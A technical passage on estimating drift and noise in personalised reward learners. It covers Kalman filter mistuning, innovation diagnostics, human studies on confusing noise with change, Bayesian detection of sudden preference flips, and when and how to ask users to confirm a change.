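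Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, applies the filter for choices to neural reward models. A neural network has too many weights for a full matrix of variances, so the filter tracks only 200 numbers that control all the weights. Zhou and Biyik tested it on 12 simulated control tasks, mostly with artificial labels, 5–15% of which were wrong. After 60 choices, it predicted new choices at least as well as four other methods that estimate uncertainty. It was also about five times as fast as training an ensemble of networks, because it processes each choice only once.

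Zhou and Biyik chose constant values for both variances by trial and error, 0.0001 for drift and 0.07 for noise. Performance was sensitive to these values, and a much larger drift variance prevented the network from learning at all. The drift term is meant to prevent overfitting, and the artificial preferences never changed.

The constant noise variance would also cause problems if they did. In the Bradley-Terry model, the variance of a choice is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a close comparison and nearly zero for an obvious one. With a constant 0.07, the filter treats a close choice like a rating with variance 1.1 instead of 4, and gives it too much weight. It also barely reacts when a user contradicts a confident prediction. With m = −4 and W = 1, a long pick moves the estimate by 0.25 in one step, compared with 0.96 if the noise variance is p(1 − p). A smaller step is useful if the pick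 was a slip, but it will make the filter slow to detect a real change of mind.

Among these methods, only the two collaborative filters estimate drift, and both of them learn from ratings.

| Method | Feedback | Drift | Noise or consistency | Did preferences change in the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Demonstrations, comparisons, stops | Assumes none | Estimated for each type | No |
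| Shejole and colleagues | Choices | Assumes none | Estimated for each worker | No |
| Son and colleagues | Choices | Fixed through the discount | Fixed by the model | Yes, in simulation |
| Losey and O'Malley | Corrections | Fixed | Fixed | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Ratings | Estimated | Estimated | Yes, in simulation |
| Gultekin and Paisley | Ratings | Estimated | Fixed | Unknown, real users |
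| Zhou and Biyik | Choices | Fixed | Fixed | No |

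## What goes wrong when drift or noise is misestimated, and how it shows

Most of the methods in the last section use drift and noise variances set by hand, and estimates from ratings can be far off too. Wrong values make the learner's estimate of the preference less accurate, and they also make the learner overestimate or underestimate that accuracy. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018), a paper on tuning Kalman filters, says that a filter should blend its predictions and measurements in the right proportions and be "aware" of how wrong it could be.

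The example throughout is a user who rates replies. The true drift variance is q = 0.01 and the true noise variance is r = 1, so the correct gain is 0.095, and the estimate then has an error variance of 0.095.

### The error at any gain

Suppose the learner uses some other fixed gain K. Before an answer arrives, its error is the old error plus the latest drift w. The update removes a fraction K of that error, but also adds a fraction K of the answer's own noise e:

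new error = (1 − K)(old error + w) − Ke

The three sources are independent, so their variances add. Once the error variance V has settled, it satisfies V = (1 − K)²(V + q) + K²r, and solving for V gives

V = [(1 − K)²q + K²r] / [K(2 − K)]

Here q and r are the true values, and the assumed values affect the true error only through K. *Performance Analysis of Distributed Filtering under Mismatched Noise Covariances* (Lyu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of formula for many hidden quantities and many sensors.

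The q term is the error from lagging behind the preference, and the r term is the error from responding to noise. At the correct gain the two are about equal, at 0.045 and 0.050. At a gain of 0.618, nearly all of the error comes from responding to noise, and at a gain of 0.01, nearly all of it comes from lag.

The table shows what happens when the learner has one of the two variances wrong by a factor of 100. The Kalman filter calculates the reported error variance from its assumed values, as K times the assumed r.

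| Mistake | Assumed q | Assumed r | Gain | True error variance | Reported error variance | Answers to absorb half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 7 |
| q too high | 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.449 | 0.618 | 0.7 |
| r too low | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.618 | 0.449 | 0.006 | 0.7 |
| q too low | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 69 |
| r too high | 0.01 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 69 |

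Overestimating q by a factor of 100 leads to the same estimates of the preference as underestimating r by a factor of 100, because both make q/r 100 times too high, and the accuracy of the estimates depends on that ratio. But the error variance the learner computes also depends on the levels of q and r, so it is 0.618 when q is overestimated and 0.006 when r is underestimated.

The order of the numbers in each row follows a general pattern. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers*, compare the reported error, the true error and the error of a correctly tuned filter when all three start equal. If the assumed drift is too high, the reported error is the largest and the correctly tuned filter's error is the smallest. If the assumed drift is too low, the true error is the largest and the reported error is the smallest. In the table,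 overestimating r likewise makes the learner underconfident, and underestimating r makes it overconfident.

The last column gives the number of answers needed to halve a gap, which is log(0.5) / log(1 − K) because each answer leaves a fraction 1 − K of the gap. If a user who rates one reply a week suddenly starts to want long replies, the correct learner would take seven weeks to get halfway to the new preference, and the learner with q too low would take more than a year. Li, Shi and colleagues prove that raising the assumed drift above its true value speeds up this recovery but increases the error at all other times. The seven-week delay is therefore a drawback of good tuning for a user whose preferences usually drift slowly. The next section covers how to recognise a sudden change.

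### How accurate the variances need to be

Smaller mistakes do surprisingly little harm. If the assumed ratio q/r is twice or half the true one, the error variance rises from 0.095 to 0.101, about 6%. If it is ten times too high or too low, the error variance is about 0.17. A rough estimate of q/r from a group of similar users is therefore good enough for most purposes.

The exception is an estimate of exactly zero, which maximum likelihood often gives for slow drift. With q = 0, the error variance in this example is 0.34 after 100 answers and 3.3 after 1,000, and it keeps growing. Lyu and colleagues prove that the true error of a mistuned filter settles under certain conditions, but a random walk with an assumed drift of zero doesn't meet them. The opposite extreme, r = 0, is much less harmful because the error variance stays at 1 however long the learner runs.

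Overestimating q is probably safer than underestimating it. The resulting error is about the same size as for an equally large underestimate, but it has an upper limit, and the learner's uncertainty estimates are too high rather than too low. The simplest protection against underestimation is to set a minimum value for the estimate of q.

A short trial won't reveal that q is too low, because every learner that starts without knowledge begins by averaging. After 20 answers, the learner with q = 0.0001 has an error variance of about 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the learner with the correct q. Its error variance is about 0.30 after 100 answers and approaches the 0.50 in the table only after several hundred. A developer who tests a design for two weeks may therefore find that a fixed reward works just as well, but that result may not hold over a longer period.

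### What false confidence does

Suppose a learner has already had a long series of answers from the user and asks a new question whenever its reported variance exceeds 0.2. Without new answers, the reported variance grows by the assumed q per step. The learner with the correct q starts at 0.095 and asks again after about 10 steps. The learner with q too low starts at 0.010 and adds only 0.0001 per step, so it waits 1,900 steps. By then drift has added 19 to the true error variance, which makes the estimate useless.

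The learner with r too low also starts out far too confident, but its q is correct, so it asks again after 19 steps. The two learners that overestimate a variance ask at every step, because even a new answer never gets their reported variance below 0.2. This wastes the user's time, and a user tired of questions may start to answer carelessly, which raises the real r.

False confidence also affects which questions the learner selects. If it selects the topic with the highest reported variance, it will choose tone, at 0.1, over length, at 0.006. The true error variance for length may be 0.449, but questions about tone won't reveal that.

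A cautious learner acts on its estimate only if the estimate is unlikely to be wrong. Suppose the estimate for the user is −0.3, a mild preference for short replies, and the learner checks with the user if the chance that they really prefer long ones is above 5%. The correct learner estimates this chance at 17% and asks. The learner with r too low estimates it at below 0.01%, and the learner with q too low estimates it at 0.1%, so neither asks, even though the true chance in both cases is about a third.

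A mistake about reply length annoys the user. Losey and O'Malley describe a robot arm that keeps a cup of coffee away from a table while it is unsure whether the user minds. If the arm were falsely confident, it would lose its reason to stay away. Any safeguard that depends on the learner's uncertainty stops working if the reported uncertainty is much too small.

### Checking the innovations

The direct test would compare the learner's estimates with the user's true preference. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that engineers can make this kind of comparison only in simulation or with an external system that measures the truth. There is no such system for preferences, so we have to rely on the innovations.

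If the learner is well tuned, its innovations have no pattern in time. If it reacts too strongly to noise, consecutive innovations are negatively correlated, because a rating that is too high by mistake pulls the estimate up and the next rating then tends to fall below the prediction. If the learner lags, its prediction stays on the same side of the preference for many answers, so neighbouring innovations tend to have the same sign. *Consistent multi-animal pose estimation in cattle using dynamic Kalman filter based tracking* (2025) describes this same symptom in a filter with q too low, which holds "stiffly" to its model and makes predictions that differ systematically from the measurements.

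A second check is to square each innovation, divide the square by the innovation's predicted variance, and average the results. The predicted variance is the learner's reported error variance plus its assumed q and r. According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), an average above one means that the filter is overconfident or its estimates are biased, and an average below one means that it is underconfident.

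| Mistake | Correlation of neighbouring innovations | Actual variance / predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| q too high | −0.30 | 0.56 |
| r too low | −0.30 | 56 |
| q too low | +0.33 | 1.5 |
| r too high | +0.33 | 0.015 |

Each mistake produces a different pair of values, so a developer can use the two checks together to identify the learner's mistake and correct it. The developer first changes the assumed ratio q/r until the correlation disappears, then multiplies both variances by the remaining ratio of actual to predicted variance. For the learner that assumes q = r = 0.01, the correlation of −0.30 means that the ratio is too high. Lowering q to 0.0001 removes the correlation, and the innovations then have a variance 100 times larger than predicted. Multiplying both values by 100 gives q = 0.01 and r = 1. The autocovariance method described earlier makes the same correction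 in one calculation.

Checking only the size of the innovations, or only their correlation, can miss a misestimate. A learner that assumes q = r = 0.557 predicts the size of its innovations perfectly, but its gain is 0.618 and its true error variance is 0.449. Only the correlation of −0.30 reveals the error. If a learner instead assumes both variances are 100 times too high, it has the right gain and its innovations are uncorrelated, so only their size reveals the error.

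Even mistakes this large take many answers to detect. With 20 answers from a well-tuned learner, the average in the second check falls between 0.48 and 1.71 in 95% of cases, so values of 0.56 and 1.5 would pass. With 100 answers, the range narrows to 0.74–1.30, which excludes both values. The correlation has a sampling error of about 0.1 with 100 answers, so −0.30 is easy to detect.

Lag is harder to detect than the table suggests, because it comes and goes slowly. If the user's preference happened to stay near the learner's estimate for the last 100 answers, both checks will look fine. The better test for lag is the plain average of a long run of innovations. Over 50 answers, this average is typically about 0.67 away from zero for the learner with q too low, and about 0.15 away for the learner with the correct q. A test at the 5% level would catch the lagging learner about two times in three.

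The checks need more data when users choose between two replies, where the innovation is y − p. For close comparisons, an error variance of 0.5 that lasts for many steps produces a correlation of only about 0.1 between neighbouring innovations, which takes several hundred choices to detect. The size check becomes a calibration check, in which users should make about 90% of the picks that the learner predicts with 90% confidence.

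### What the checks miss

A learner can pass every check on its innovations and still be wrong about the preference. Suppose the format of the question shifts all of a user's ratings up by 0.5. The learner's estimate will also be 0.5 too high, so its predictions will match the shifted ratings and the innovations will reveal no error. The learner reports an error variance of 0.095, but the true mean squared error is 0.345, because the shift adds its square, 0.25.

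A drifting rating scale is worse. If the preference and the scale each drift with a variance of 0.005 per step, their sum is a random walk with q = 0.01, as the learner assumes. After 100 answers the scale has typically moved by about 0.7, and the learner has counted all of that movement as a change in what the user wants. The learner still predicts the ratings as well as possible, so no statistic based on the innovations can reveal the error, but the anchor questions described earlier can.

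Engineers can see a version of this problem in simulations, where they know the truth. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) tests a filter that tracks simulated drones. Its innovations were smaller than predicted, which normally means a filter is too cautious. But the squared error in the drone's estimated position and velocity, scaled by the error the filter reported, averaged 23.29 when it should have averaged 4, so the filter was overconfident. Changing the assumed noise couldn't fix both problems, because raising it would make the innovations look even smaller relative to the prediction, and lowering it would make the filter more overconfident. With a preference learner, we would see only the small innovations and miss the overconfidence, because we don't know the true preferences.

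Discarding surprising answers also distorts the size check. Many developers remove ratings that look like mistakes, and *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual interpretation doesn't apply to the answers that remain. If a well-tuned learner drops every answer more than two predicted standard deviations from its prediction, the average for the rest is 0.77 instead of 1, so the learner seems underconfident. If the innovations really have 1.5 times the predicted variance, the average after discarding is 0.93. A lagging learner would therefore seem slightly underconfident, because the developer discarded the answers that could have revealed the lag. The check should use all the answers, including those the learner ignored.

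Averaging over users can hide mistakes too. Suppose half the users are careful (r = 0.5), half are careless (r = 1.5), and the learner assumes r = 1 for everyone. The ratio of actual to predicted variance is 0.52 for the careful users and 1.48 for the careless ones, but 1.00 for the whole group. The correlations are close to zero in both halves. Calculating the ratio for each user, or at least for groups of users, avoids hiding the mistake.

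A check can also fail when q and r are correct. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) points out that innovations become correlated if successive changes in the hidden quantity are correlated. For example, a user learning a technical subject may want slightly more detail every week. If the preference rises by 0.02 per step, a learner with the correct gain for a random walk will predict ratings 0.21 too low on average. Raising q would reduce this lag but make the estimates noisier, while adding a trend to the model would address the cause.

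### People who confuse noise with change

Psychologists have studied how people handle the same problem when they track a changing reward themselves. They call the gain the learning rate.

Piray and Daw simulated learners that can't estimate one of the two variances, and found that they adjust their learning rate in the wrong direction when that variance changes. A learner that can't recognise noise treats noisier outcomes as faster change, so its learning rate goes up when it should go down. A learner that can't recognise change makes the opposite mistake, lowering its learning rate when change speeds up.

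The local-level model shows why. Suppose a learner holds q fixed at 0.01 and estimates only r, from the variance of the changes between successive answers. If the true q rises from 0.01 to 1 while r stays at 1, that variance rises from 2.01 to 3. The learner concludes that r is now about 1.5 and lowers its gain from 0.095 to 0.079, when it should have raised it to 0.618. In the earlier example of the tired annotator, the learner made the reverse mistake because it held r fixed.

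Piray and Daw used these simulations to reinterpret earlier experiments. In one, rats with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about rewards and threats, learned more slowly after a sudden change in what a light predicted, whereas healthy rats learned faster. The slower learning is expected of a learner that mistakes change for noise. In a study of 44 people, those with high social anxiety did worse than the others mainly when the task was stable. This fits a learner that mistakes noise for change, because a high gain does the most harm when nothing is changing. The evidence on anxiety is mixed. One study they discuss found no significant overall effect of anxiety on learning rates, while larger studies found higher rates in anxious people. The simulations also explain results that were already known, which is easier than predicting new ones.

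Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, tested 70 people. On each trial, participants chose between two shapes and then saw how much money each had won and lost. In some blocks the average amounts stayed constant, and in others they jumped every 9 to 15 trials. The standard deviation of the noise was either 5 or 35 pence. Participants were not told that there were two kinds of variation. High noise and frequent jumps produced a similar range of outcomes, so participants could distinguish them only by the order of the outcomes.

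Participants correctly raised their learning rates when the averages jumped, but a 49-fold increase in the noise variance had no consistent effect on those rates. When the averages were constant, people learned faster in noisy blocks than in quiet ones (p = 0.031), as if the noise were a sign of change. When the averages jumped, noise lowered their learning rates slightly, but not significantly. A statistical model given the same outcomes lowered its learning rate when the noise rose, so the outcomes contained the information participants needed to do the same.

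Pulcu and Browning reproduced this behaviour by making the model's estimates of both variances coarser. The coarser model often classified noisy trials as periods of rapid change, which suggests that people respond to noise but estimate it badly. However, they chose the degree of coarseness to match each participant's choices, so the close match is partly a result of that fitting. As a more independent test, they measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen when people revise their beliefs. Pupil size followed the coarse model's estimates better than it followed the actual conditions of the task.

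McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning*, found a similar interaction in two experiments with 80 and 160 people, who guessed which of two cups hid a coin. More frequent reversals led to higher learning rates only when the noise was low. In the first experiment, participants switched cups more often after both losses and wins when the noise was high, so they may just have been choosing more randomly rather than mistaking noise for change. The links with anxiety differed between the two experiments.

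A much larger study found more favourable results. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) had 2,532 people move a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movement was the drift, and wind blowing the bags off course was the noise. Fang and Piray measured the learning rate directly, by comparing how far people moved the bucket with how far they had missed. As a group, participants raised their learning rates when the bird moved more and lowered them when the wind was stronger.

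The instructions may explain much of the difference. Fang and Piray's participants knew there was a bird and a wind, but they had to work out the strength of each from the outcomes. The tasks differed in other ways too, so we can't be sure, but it seems plausible that people separate drift from noise better when they know both exist.

The group average also hides large differences between people. Fang and Piray classified 349 participants (14%) as blind to noise, because their learning rates rose with both the wind and the bird's movement, and another 315 (12%) as blind to change, because their learning rates fell with both. Only 526 (21%) clearly showed the correct pattern, with learning rates that rose with the bird's movement and fell with the wind. The remaining 53% fitted none of the three groups. Some people were probably placed in the blind groups by chance, since a learning rate estimated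 from one block is noisy. Testing the same people twice would show how many of them belong there.

The noise-blind group scored higher than the change-blind group on anxiety and depression, but lower on gambling and similar problems. Across the whole sample, however, anxiety was not linked to how people responded to noise. More anxious people had higher learning rates in general, so the evidence that they specifically mistake noise for change is still weak.

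These experiments give developers of reward learners a reason not to set q by eye. A developer looking at a plot of one user's erratic ratings has the same task as Pulcu and Browning's participants, and may well mistake noise for changes in taste. Users can make this mistake about themselves too. If someone is still finding out whether they like long replies, and changes their mind after every bad one, their answers will reflect real changes of opinion. A learner that tracks this opinion accurately will switch back and forth with the user, even though the replies that suit them best have stayed the same.

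## Telling a sudden change of mind from a run of stray answers

Some preferences change suddenly. A user who wanted short replies on Friday may want long ones on Monday because of a new job, and a diagnosis can change what someone wants from medical advice. A learner tuned to slow drift can take seven answers to adjust halfway to such a change, as in the last section's example.

A random walk is a poor model of preferences that change suddenly. Suppose a user's preference stays constant, except that before each rating it has a 1% chance of jumping up or down by 4. The variance of the change per step is 0.01 × 4² = 0.16. With a noise variance of 1, a Kalman filter tuned to these values has a gain of 0.33 and an error variance of 0.33, whether or not the preference has jumped recently. Someone who knew when the last jump happened could average all the ratings since then, which would give an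 error variance of 0.02 after 50 ratings. The filter does worse because its model spreads the variance of rare, large jumps evenly over every step.

### How many contrary answers make a flip likely

Bayesian changepoint detection estimates when a preference changed suddenly. Suppose a user has preferred short replies so far, follows their preference in 80% of choices, and has a 1% chance per choice of switching to the opposite preference. They now pick several long replies in a row.

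Each long pick had a probability of 0.8 if the preference flipped just before the first of these picks, and 0.2 if it didn't flip and the pick was a slip. Every long pick therefore multiplies the odds of a flip by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds start at 1 to 99, so they are 64 to 99 after three long picks and 256 to 99 after four. If the user follows their preference 95% of the time, each long pick multiplies the odds by 19.

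| Contrary answers in a row | Chance of a flip, 80% consistent | Chance of a flip, 95% consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 16% |
| 2 | 14% | 78% |
| 3 | 39% | 99% |
| 4 | 72% | over 99% |
| 5 | 91% | over 99% |

These figures are slightly too low, because the flip could also have happened in the middle of the run, or before it, with a slip hiding the change. A program can account for every possible time of the flip by taking two steps per answer. If f is the probability that the preference has flipped, the program first replaces f with 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f), since the preference may have changed since the last answer. It then multiplies the odds of a flip by 4 after a long pick or divides them by 4 after a short one. After many short picks, f settles at about 0.3%, and four long picks then raise it to 5%, 20%, 51% and 81%.

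This calculation also handles interrupted runs. A short pick cancels one long pick, so two long picks, a short one and two more long ones are about as much evidence as three long picks in a row. If the new preference could be anything, not just the opposite of the old one, the method keeps a probability for each possible date of the last change and, for each date, estimates the preference from the answers since then.

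If the learner assumes flips are ten times rarer, it needs only one or two more contrary answers to reach the same confidence. News about the user can have a larger effect. Suppose the user mentions a new job, and such events reverse a preference about length 15% of the time. After two long picks, the chance of a flip is then 74%, about the same as after four long picks without the news.

### What a wrong noise estimate costs

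A learner that assumes 95% consistency will switch after two contrary answers in a row. If the user is really 80% consistent, two slips in a row are common:

| Contrary answers required in a row | Average choices until a false alarm | Average choices to notice a real flip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 155 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 780 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 3,905 | 10.3 |

When real changes happen every 100 choices on average, the rule of two causes about three false alarms for every real change. The rule of four causes one false alarm for every eight real changes, but takes more than four choices longer to detect each change.

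If the learner can switch back just as easily, false alarms do moderate damage. The learner acts on the wrong preference in roughly 11% of choices with the rule of two and 8% with the rule of four. False alarms do more harm if the learner deletes the user's old answers each time it detects a change, because it then has to relearn everything else about the user. Keeping the old answers but giving them less weight is safer.

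The opposite mistake, underestimating the user's consistency, does little harm. If the user is 95% consistent and the learner assumes 80%, it waits for four contrary answers and detects a real flip after 4.6 choices on average instead of 2.2. Underestimating is therefore the safer error, and Ghosal and colleagues found the same for learning a fixed reward.

Consistency is hard to estimate accurately, though. If nobody's tastes had changed, the three-day retest of 75 comparisons described earlier puts the chance of picking the preferred reply between 0.69 and 0.88. Over that range, it takes three to six contrary answers to make a flip more likely than not. The number also depends on the questions, because contrary answers are much weaker evidence when the replies are nearly equal than when the comparison is easy.

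### Needs that last for one task

The calculation treats slips as independent, but a user may pick long replies all afternoon because one report requires detail. Suppose a session has a 1% chance of following a lasting change and a 2% chance of involving such a one-off need. After four long picks, the chance of a lasting change is 30%, compared with 59% for a one-off need and 11% for slips. More long picks in the same session would make slips less likely but wouldn't change the ratio between the other two. If one-off needs end by the next day, two long picks the following morning raise the chance of a lasting change to 87%.

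*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants built from more than a million records of social media use, similarly treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible shift. Each explicit action, such as a like, adds one point to a pattern's support score, and each implicit one, such as lingering on a post, adds half a point. A pattern counts as a lasting preference once it has 20 points from explicit actions or 50 from implicit ones. A short-term interest, such as one tied to a trip, needs only three points.

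Jiang and colleagues chose these thresholds by trial on their own data, and a high threshold makes sense for weak signals. If an action matches the user's preference only 55% of the time, contrary actions have to outnumber the others by 23 before a flip is more likely than not. For deliberate choices that match the preference 80% of the time, a threshold of 20 would detect a flip far too late.

The benchmark can't show how often real people change their minds. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and resamples them to create artificial users. When one of these users' tastes appear to change, part of the change may come from switching between different people's records.

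### A detector that always finds the same amount of drift

*SPRInG*, the method for updating a personal language model that can mistake passing noise for drift, doesn't ask whether a change has occurred. It starts with a general model and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each user. When a new batch of the user's writing arrives, it gives each text a score:

score = log(p_base / p_adapted) + log(p_base)

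Here p_base is the probability of the text under the general model and p_adapted is its probability with the user's current adapter. The first term is high for texts that the adapter predicts badly compared with the general model, which is meant to indicate a new preference. The second term is meant to exclude gibberish, to which both models assign low probability. The method then trains the adapter on the 30% of texts with the highest scores.

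Because the cutoff is a percentage, the method selects 30 texts out of 100 even if the user's preferences haven't changed. If all 100 reflect a new preference, it discards 70 of them. A fixed threshold, set during a period when the user's preferences were probably stable, would at least let the number of selected texts rise and fall with the amount of change.

The tests used abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 shoppers, with each person's texts divided into five periods. The full system's output overlapped more with what people actually wrote than any other method's did. On ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, it scored 0.350 for abstracts and 0.326 for reviews, compared with 0.337 and 0.312 for the best competing method. But the full system also looks up the user's earlier texts while writing. The adapter alone scored 0.324 for abstracts and 0.313 for reviews, so selecting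 texts for "drift" did not by itself beat the best competitor on abstracts.

Comparisons between ways of choosing the training texts are more informative:

| Texts used to update the adapter | Abstracts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Random 30% | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Highest-scoring 30% | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| Lowest-scoring 30% | 0.284 | 0.309 |

For abstracts, half of the improvement over using every text came from training on fewer texts. The other half came from the score, but probably not because it detects change. A version that ignored the user's adapter and ranked texts only by their probability under the general model scored 0.323 for abstracts and 0.313 for reviews, so choosing typical, well-formed texts worked as well as looking for new preferences.

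*SPRInG* also checks whether users' writing changed at all by comparing the difference between each person's first and last periods with random variation within that person's texts. The differences over time were 1.9 to 7.1 times as large as the random variation for abstracts and 2.2 to 4.3 times as large for reviews. Random variation alone would not produce differences this large, but a researcher moving to a new topic or a shopper starting to buy different products would. *SPRInG* itself warns against treating every difference over time as a change in preference.

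The same comparison would work for ratings. A developer can shuffle a user's answers many times and check whether early and late answers differ more in the real order than in most of the shuffled ones. Shuffling whole days rather than single answers would keep a run of stray answers in one afternoon from looking like a lasting change.

One experiment on sudden change replaced a user's texts with a stranger's for two periods, then switched back. ROUGE-1 was at most 0.007 lower than with an uninterrupted history. This suggests that the system recovers well when it receives a whole batch of new writing before each test. It doesn't show whether the system can avoid following a few unrepresentative texts.

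### Reacting to the first surprise

PEARL, the method that explores more after an unusually large prediction error, responds much faster. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that its running average of errors reaches at least half the new error level after one interaction, provided the errors stay high. They call this a detection delay of one interaction. However, the average gives 70% of its weight to the latest error, so a single careless rating raises it just as quickly. The two cases differ only afterwards, when the effect of the careless rating falls to 30% of its initial size after one more answer and 9% after two.

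In the experiments, preferences changed and then settled. For the main one, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy reversed people's ratings of chatbot replies for a quarter, half or three quarters of users after the initial training, so that the best replies became the worst. Preferences then stayed fixed. In another test, preferences shifted quickly at first and then stopped changing. Neither test included users whose preferences kept changing, or seemed to change and then went back.

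With half the users reversed, PEARL reached an average reward of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1 after ten passes through the same interactions, compared with 0.601 for a learner that always chose the reply it predicted to be best. After the first pass, the difference was only 0.004, which could be chance. At that point, PEARL was behind by 0.013 with a quarter of users reversed, and clearly ahead only with three quarters reversed. Since real users don't answer the same questions ten times, the first pass is probably the better guide to a live system.

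Raising uncertainty specifically after surprises also added little. When PEARL didn't raise its uncertainty after unusually large errors, the reward was 0.616. A version that raised its uncertainty after every answer reached 0.637, or 84% of the improvement. A learner may therefore get most of the benefit by never becoming too certain, without deciding which surprises reflect real changes in preference.

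### One correction, if corrections are never wrong

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, study an assistant that keeps written notes on each user's preferences. It can ask a question before acting if its notes don't cover the request, and the user can correct it afterwards. They prove that the corrections are necessary when preferences switch.

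The proof considers a user whose preference between two options switches at a random time. The requests look the same before and after the switch, and the assistant's notes seem to answer them, so it never asks. Without corrections, it can't know when to change its behaviour. Its best plan is to change halfway through, which still leads to an average of 25 mistakes in 100 rounds. An assistant that updates after its first mistake makes one mistake per switch.

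The second result depends on the assumption that every correction reveals the right action. The paper also assumes that answers to questions asked beforehand contain no errors. If the user is only 80% consistent, an assistant that always believes the latest correction will be wrong about 20 times in 100 rounds, even if the preference never switches. That is nearly as bad as ignoring corrections is in the proof's example. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback and suggest that future versions could detect conflicts and ask about them.

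Their experiments used language models to play 40 users of a household robot and 20 online shoppers. After the assistant had learned each user's preferences, the researchers changed them, gave the assistant a chance to adapt, and then tested it without any feedback:

| Feedback during adaptation | Household robot, correct | Shopping, correct |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 35.7% | 56.0% |
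| Corrections after acting only | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the assistant that could only ask beforehand stopped asking once its notes seemed complete. It kept acting on old preferences and so did worse than an assistant with no memory. A learner that asks only when it lacks information will miss a sudden change, because it still has the old information. It should also ask when recent answers contradict what it has stored.

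### Noise and sudden change tested separately

*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) comes closer to testing both problems. Its simulated assistant chooses among six tools for each kind of request, such as six services for ordering coffee, and learns from whether the user was satisfied. In one test, 20% of the feedback was reversed at random. In another, every user's preferences changed halfway through 500 rounds.

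They compared a simple table of success rates with a bandit, a learner that adds a bonus to options it has tried less often. A language model overrode either one when the user named a tool.

| | Success-rate table | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal feedback | 42.2% | 45.6% |
| 20% of feedback reversed | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| New preferences halfway | 29.6% | 41.6% |

The bandit did clearly better than the table after the sudden change, because the table kept choosing tools that had worked in the past. With reversed feedback, the two were almost equal. The bandit lost twice as much accuracy from noise as from the change in preferences.

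Gan and colleagues explain why noise slows learning so much. Reversing a fraction p of the feedback multiplies the difference in success rate between any two tools by 1 − 2p. With 20% reversed, the difference is 60% of its original size, so the learner needs about 2.8 times as many rounds to detect it.

The study never combined reversed feedback with a sudden change. In the test with new preferences, users varied from request to request in which tool they wanted, but their feedback was accurate. A developer needs to know what happens when a favourite tool receives several bad ratings that could reflect either noise or a change in preference. A natural way to test this is to simulate four groups of users, with and without noise and with and without a change, and record false alarms as well as accuracy.

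Recovery was also easier because the change came early. With ten kinds of request, the bandit had only about 25 rounds of data on each before the change. It doesn't discount old results, so a change after 2,500 rounds would have left it with ten times as much outdated evidence to overcome.

### When to ask the user

After three contrary answers from the 80% consistent user, a flip has a probability of 39%, and both switching and staying are risky. The learner can also ask. Let f be the probability of a flip, S the cost of switching by mistake, M the cost of missing a real flip and c the cost of the question. If the user's answer is reliable, asking is better than either alternative when

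c < f × M and c < (1 − f) × S

If either mistake leads to five poor replies and the question is as annoying as one, the learner should ask when f is between 20% and 80%. In the first table, this means waiting after two contrary answers, asking after three or four, and switching without a question after five. If 5% of answers to the question are wrong, the range narrows to 25–75%, but the learner should still ask after three or four. When the user's preference hasn't changed, a learner that asks after three contrary answers in a row will ask needlessly about once every 155 choices.

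The range of f in which the robot should ask shifts when one mistake is worse than the other. Consider a robot arm that avoids carrying coffee over a laptop, whose user has recently guided it across the laptop several times. Suppose the penalty is 20 for wrongly dropping the precaution, 2 for wrongly keeping it, and 1 for asking a question. The robot should then ask when f, the probability that the user's preference has changed, is between 50% and 95%. Below 50%, it should keep avoiding the laptop.

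The learner can often wait for more choices instead of asking. A direct answer that is right 95% of the time multiplies or divides the odds by 19, about as much as two more choices with 80% consistency. The learner can wait for those if the user makes ten choices a day, but if the user makes one a week, a question saves about two weeks. Liang and colleagues allowed at most one question per task to limit the burden on users, but left measuring that burden to later work.

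### Wording the question

"You seem to prefer longer replies now. Should I make them longer?" is a poor question because it suggests an answer. Suppose that 95% of users whose preference has flipped would say yes, but so would 30% of those whose preference hasn't, because agreeing is easy. A yes then multiplies the odds of a flip by only 3.2, less than a single ordinary choice does. It would raise a 39% probability of a flip to 67%. With a neutral question that only 5% of unchanged users answer wrongly, the same answer would raise it to 92%.

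A more neutral version is "For questions like this one, do you prefer short replies, long replies, or does it not matter?" The program should randomise the order of the first two options and shouldn't mention the user's recent choices, which could anchor the answer. If the user picks long replies, the program can then ask whether that applies only to the current task or also to similar questions in future, which helps separate a one-off need from a lasting change.

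Showing the user two replies that differ mainly in length may work better than asking what length they prefer, since people can say they like detail and still pick the shorter reply. The content of the two should match as closely as possible, or the user may choose the longer reply for a fact that the shorter one leaves out.

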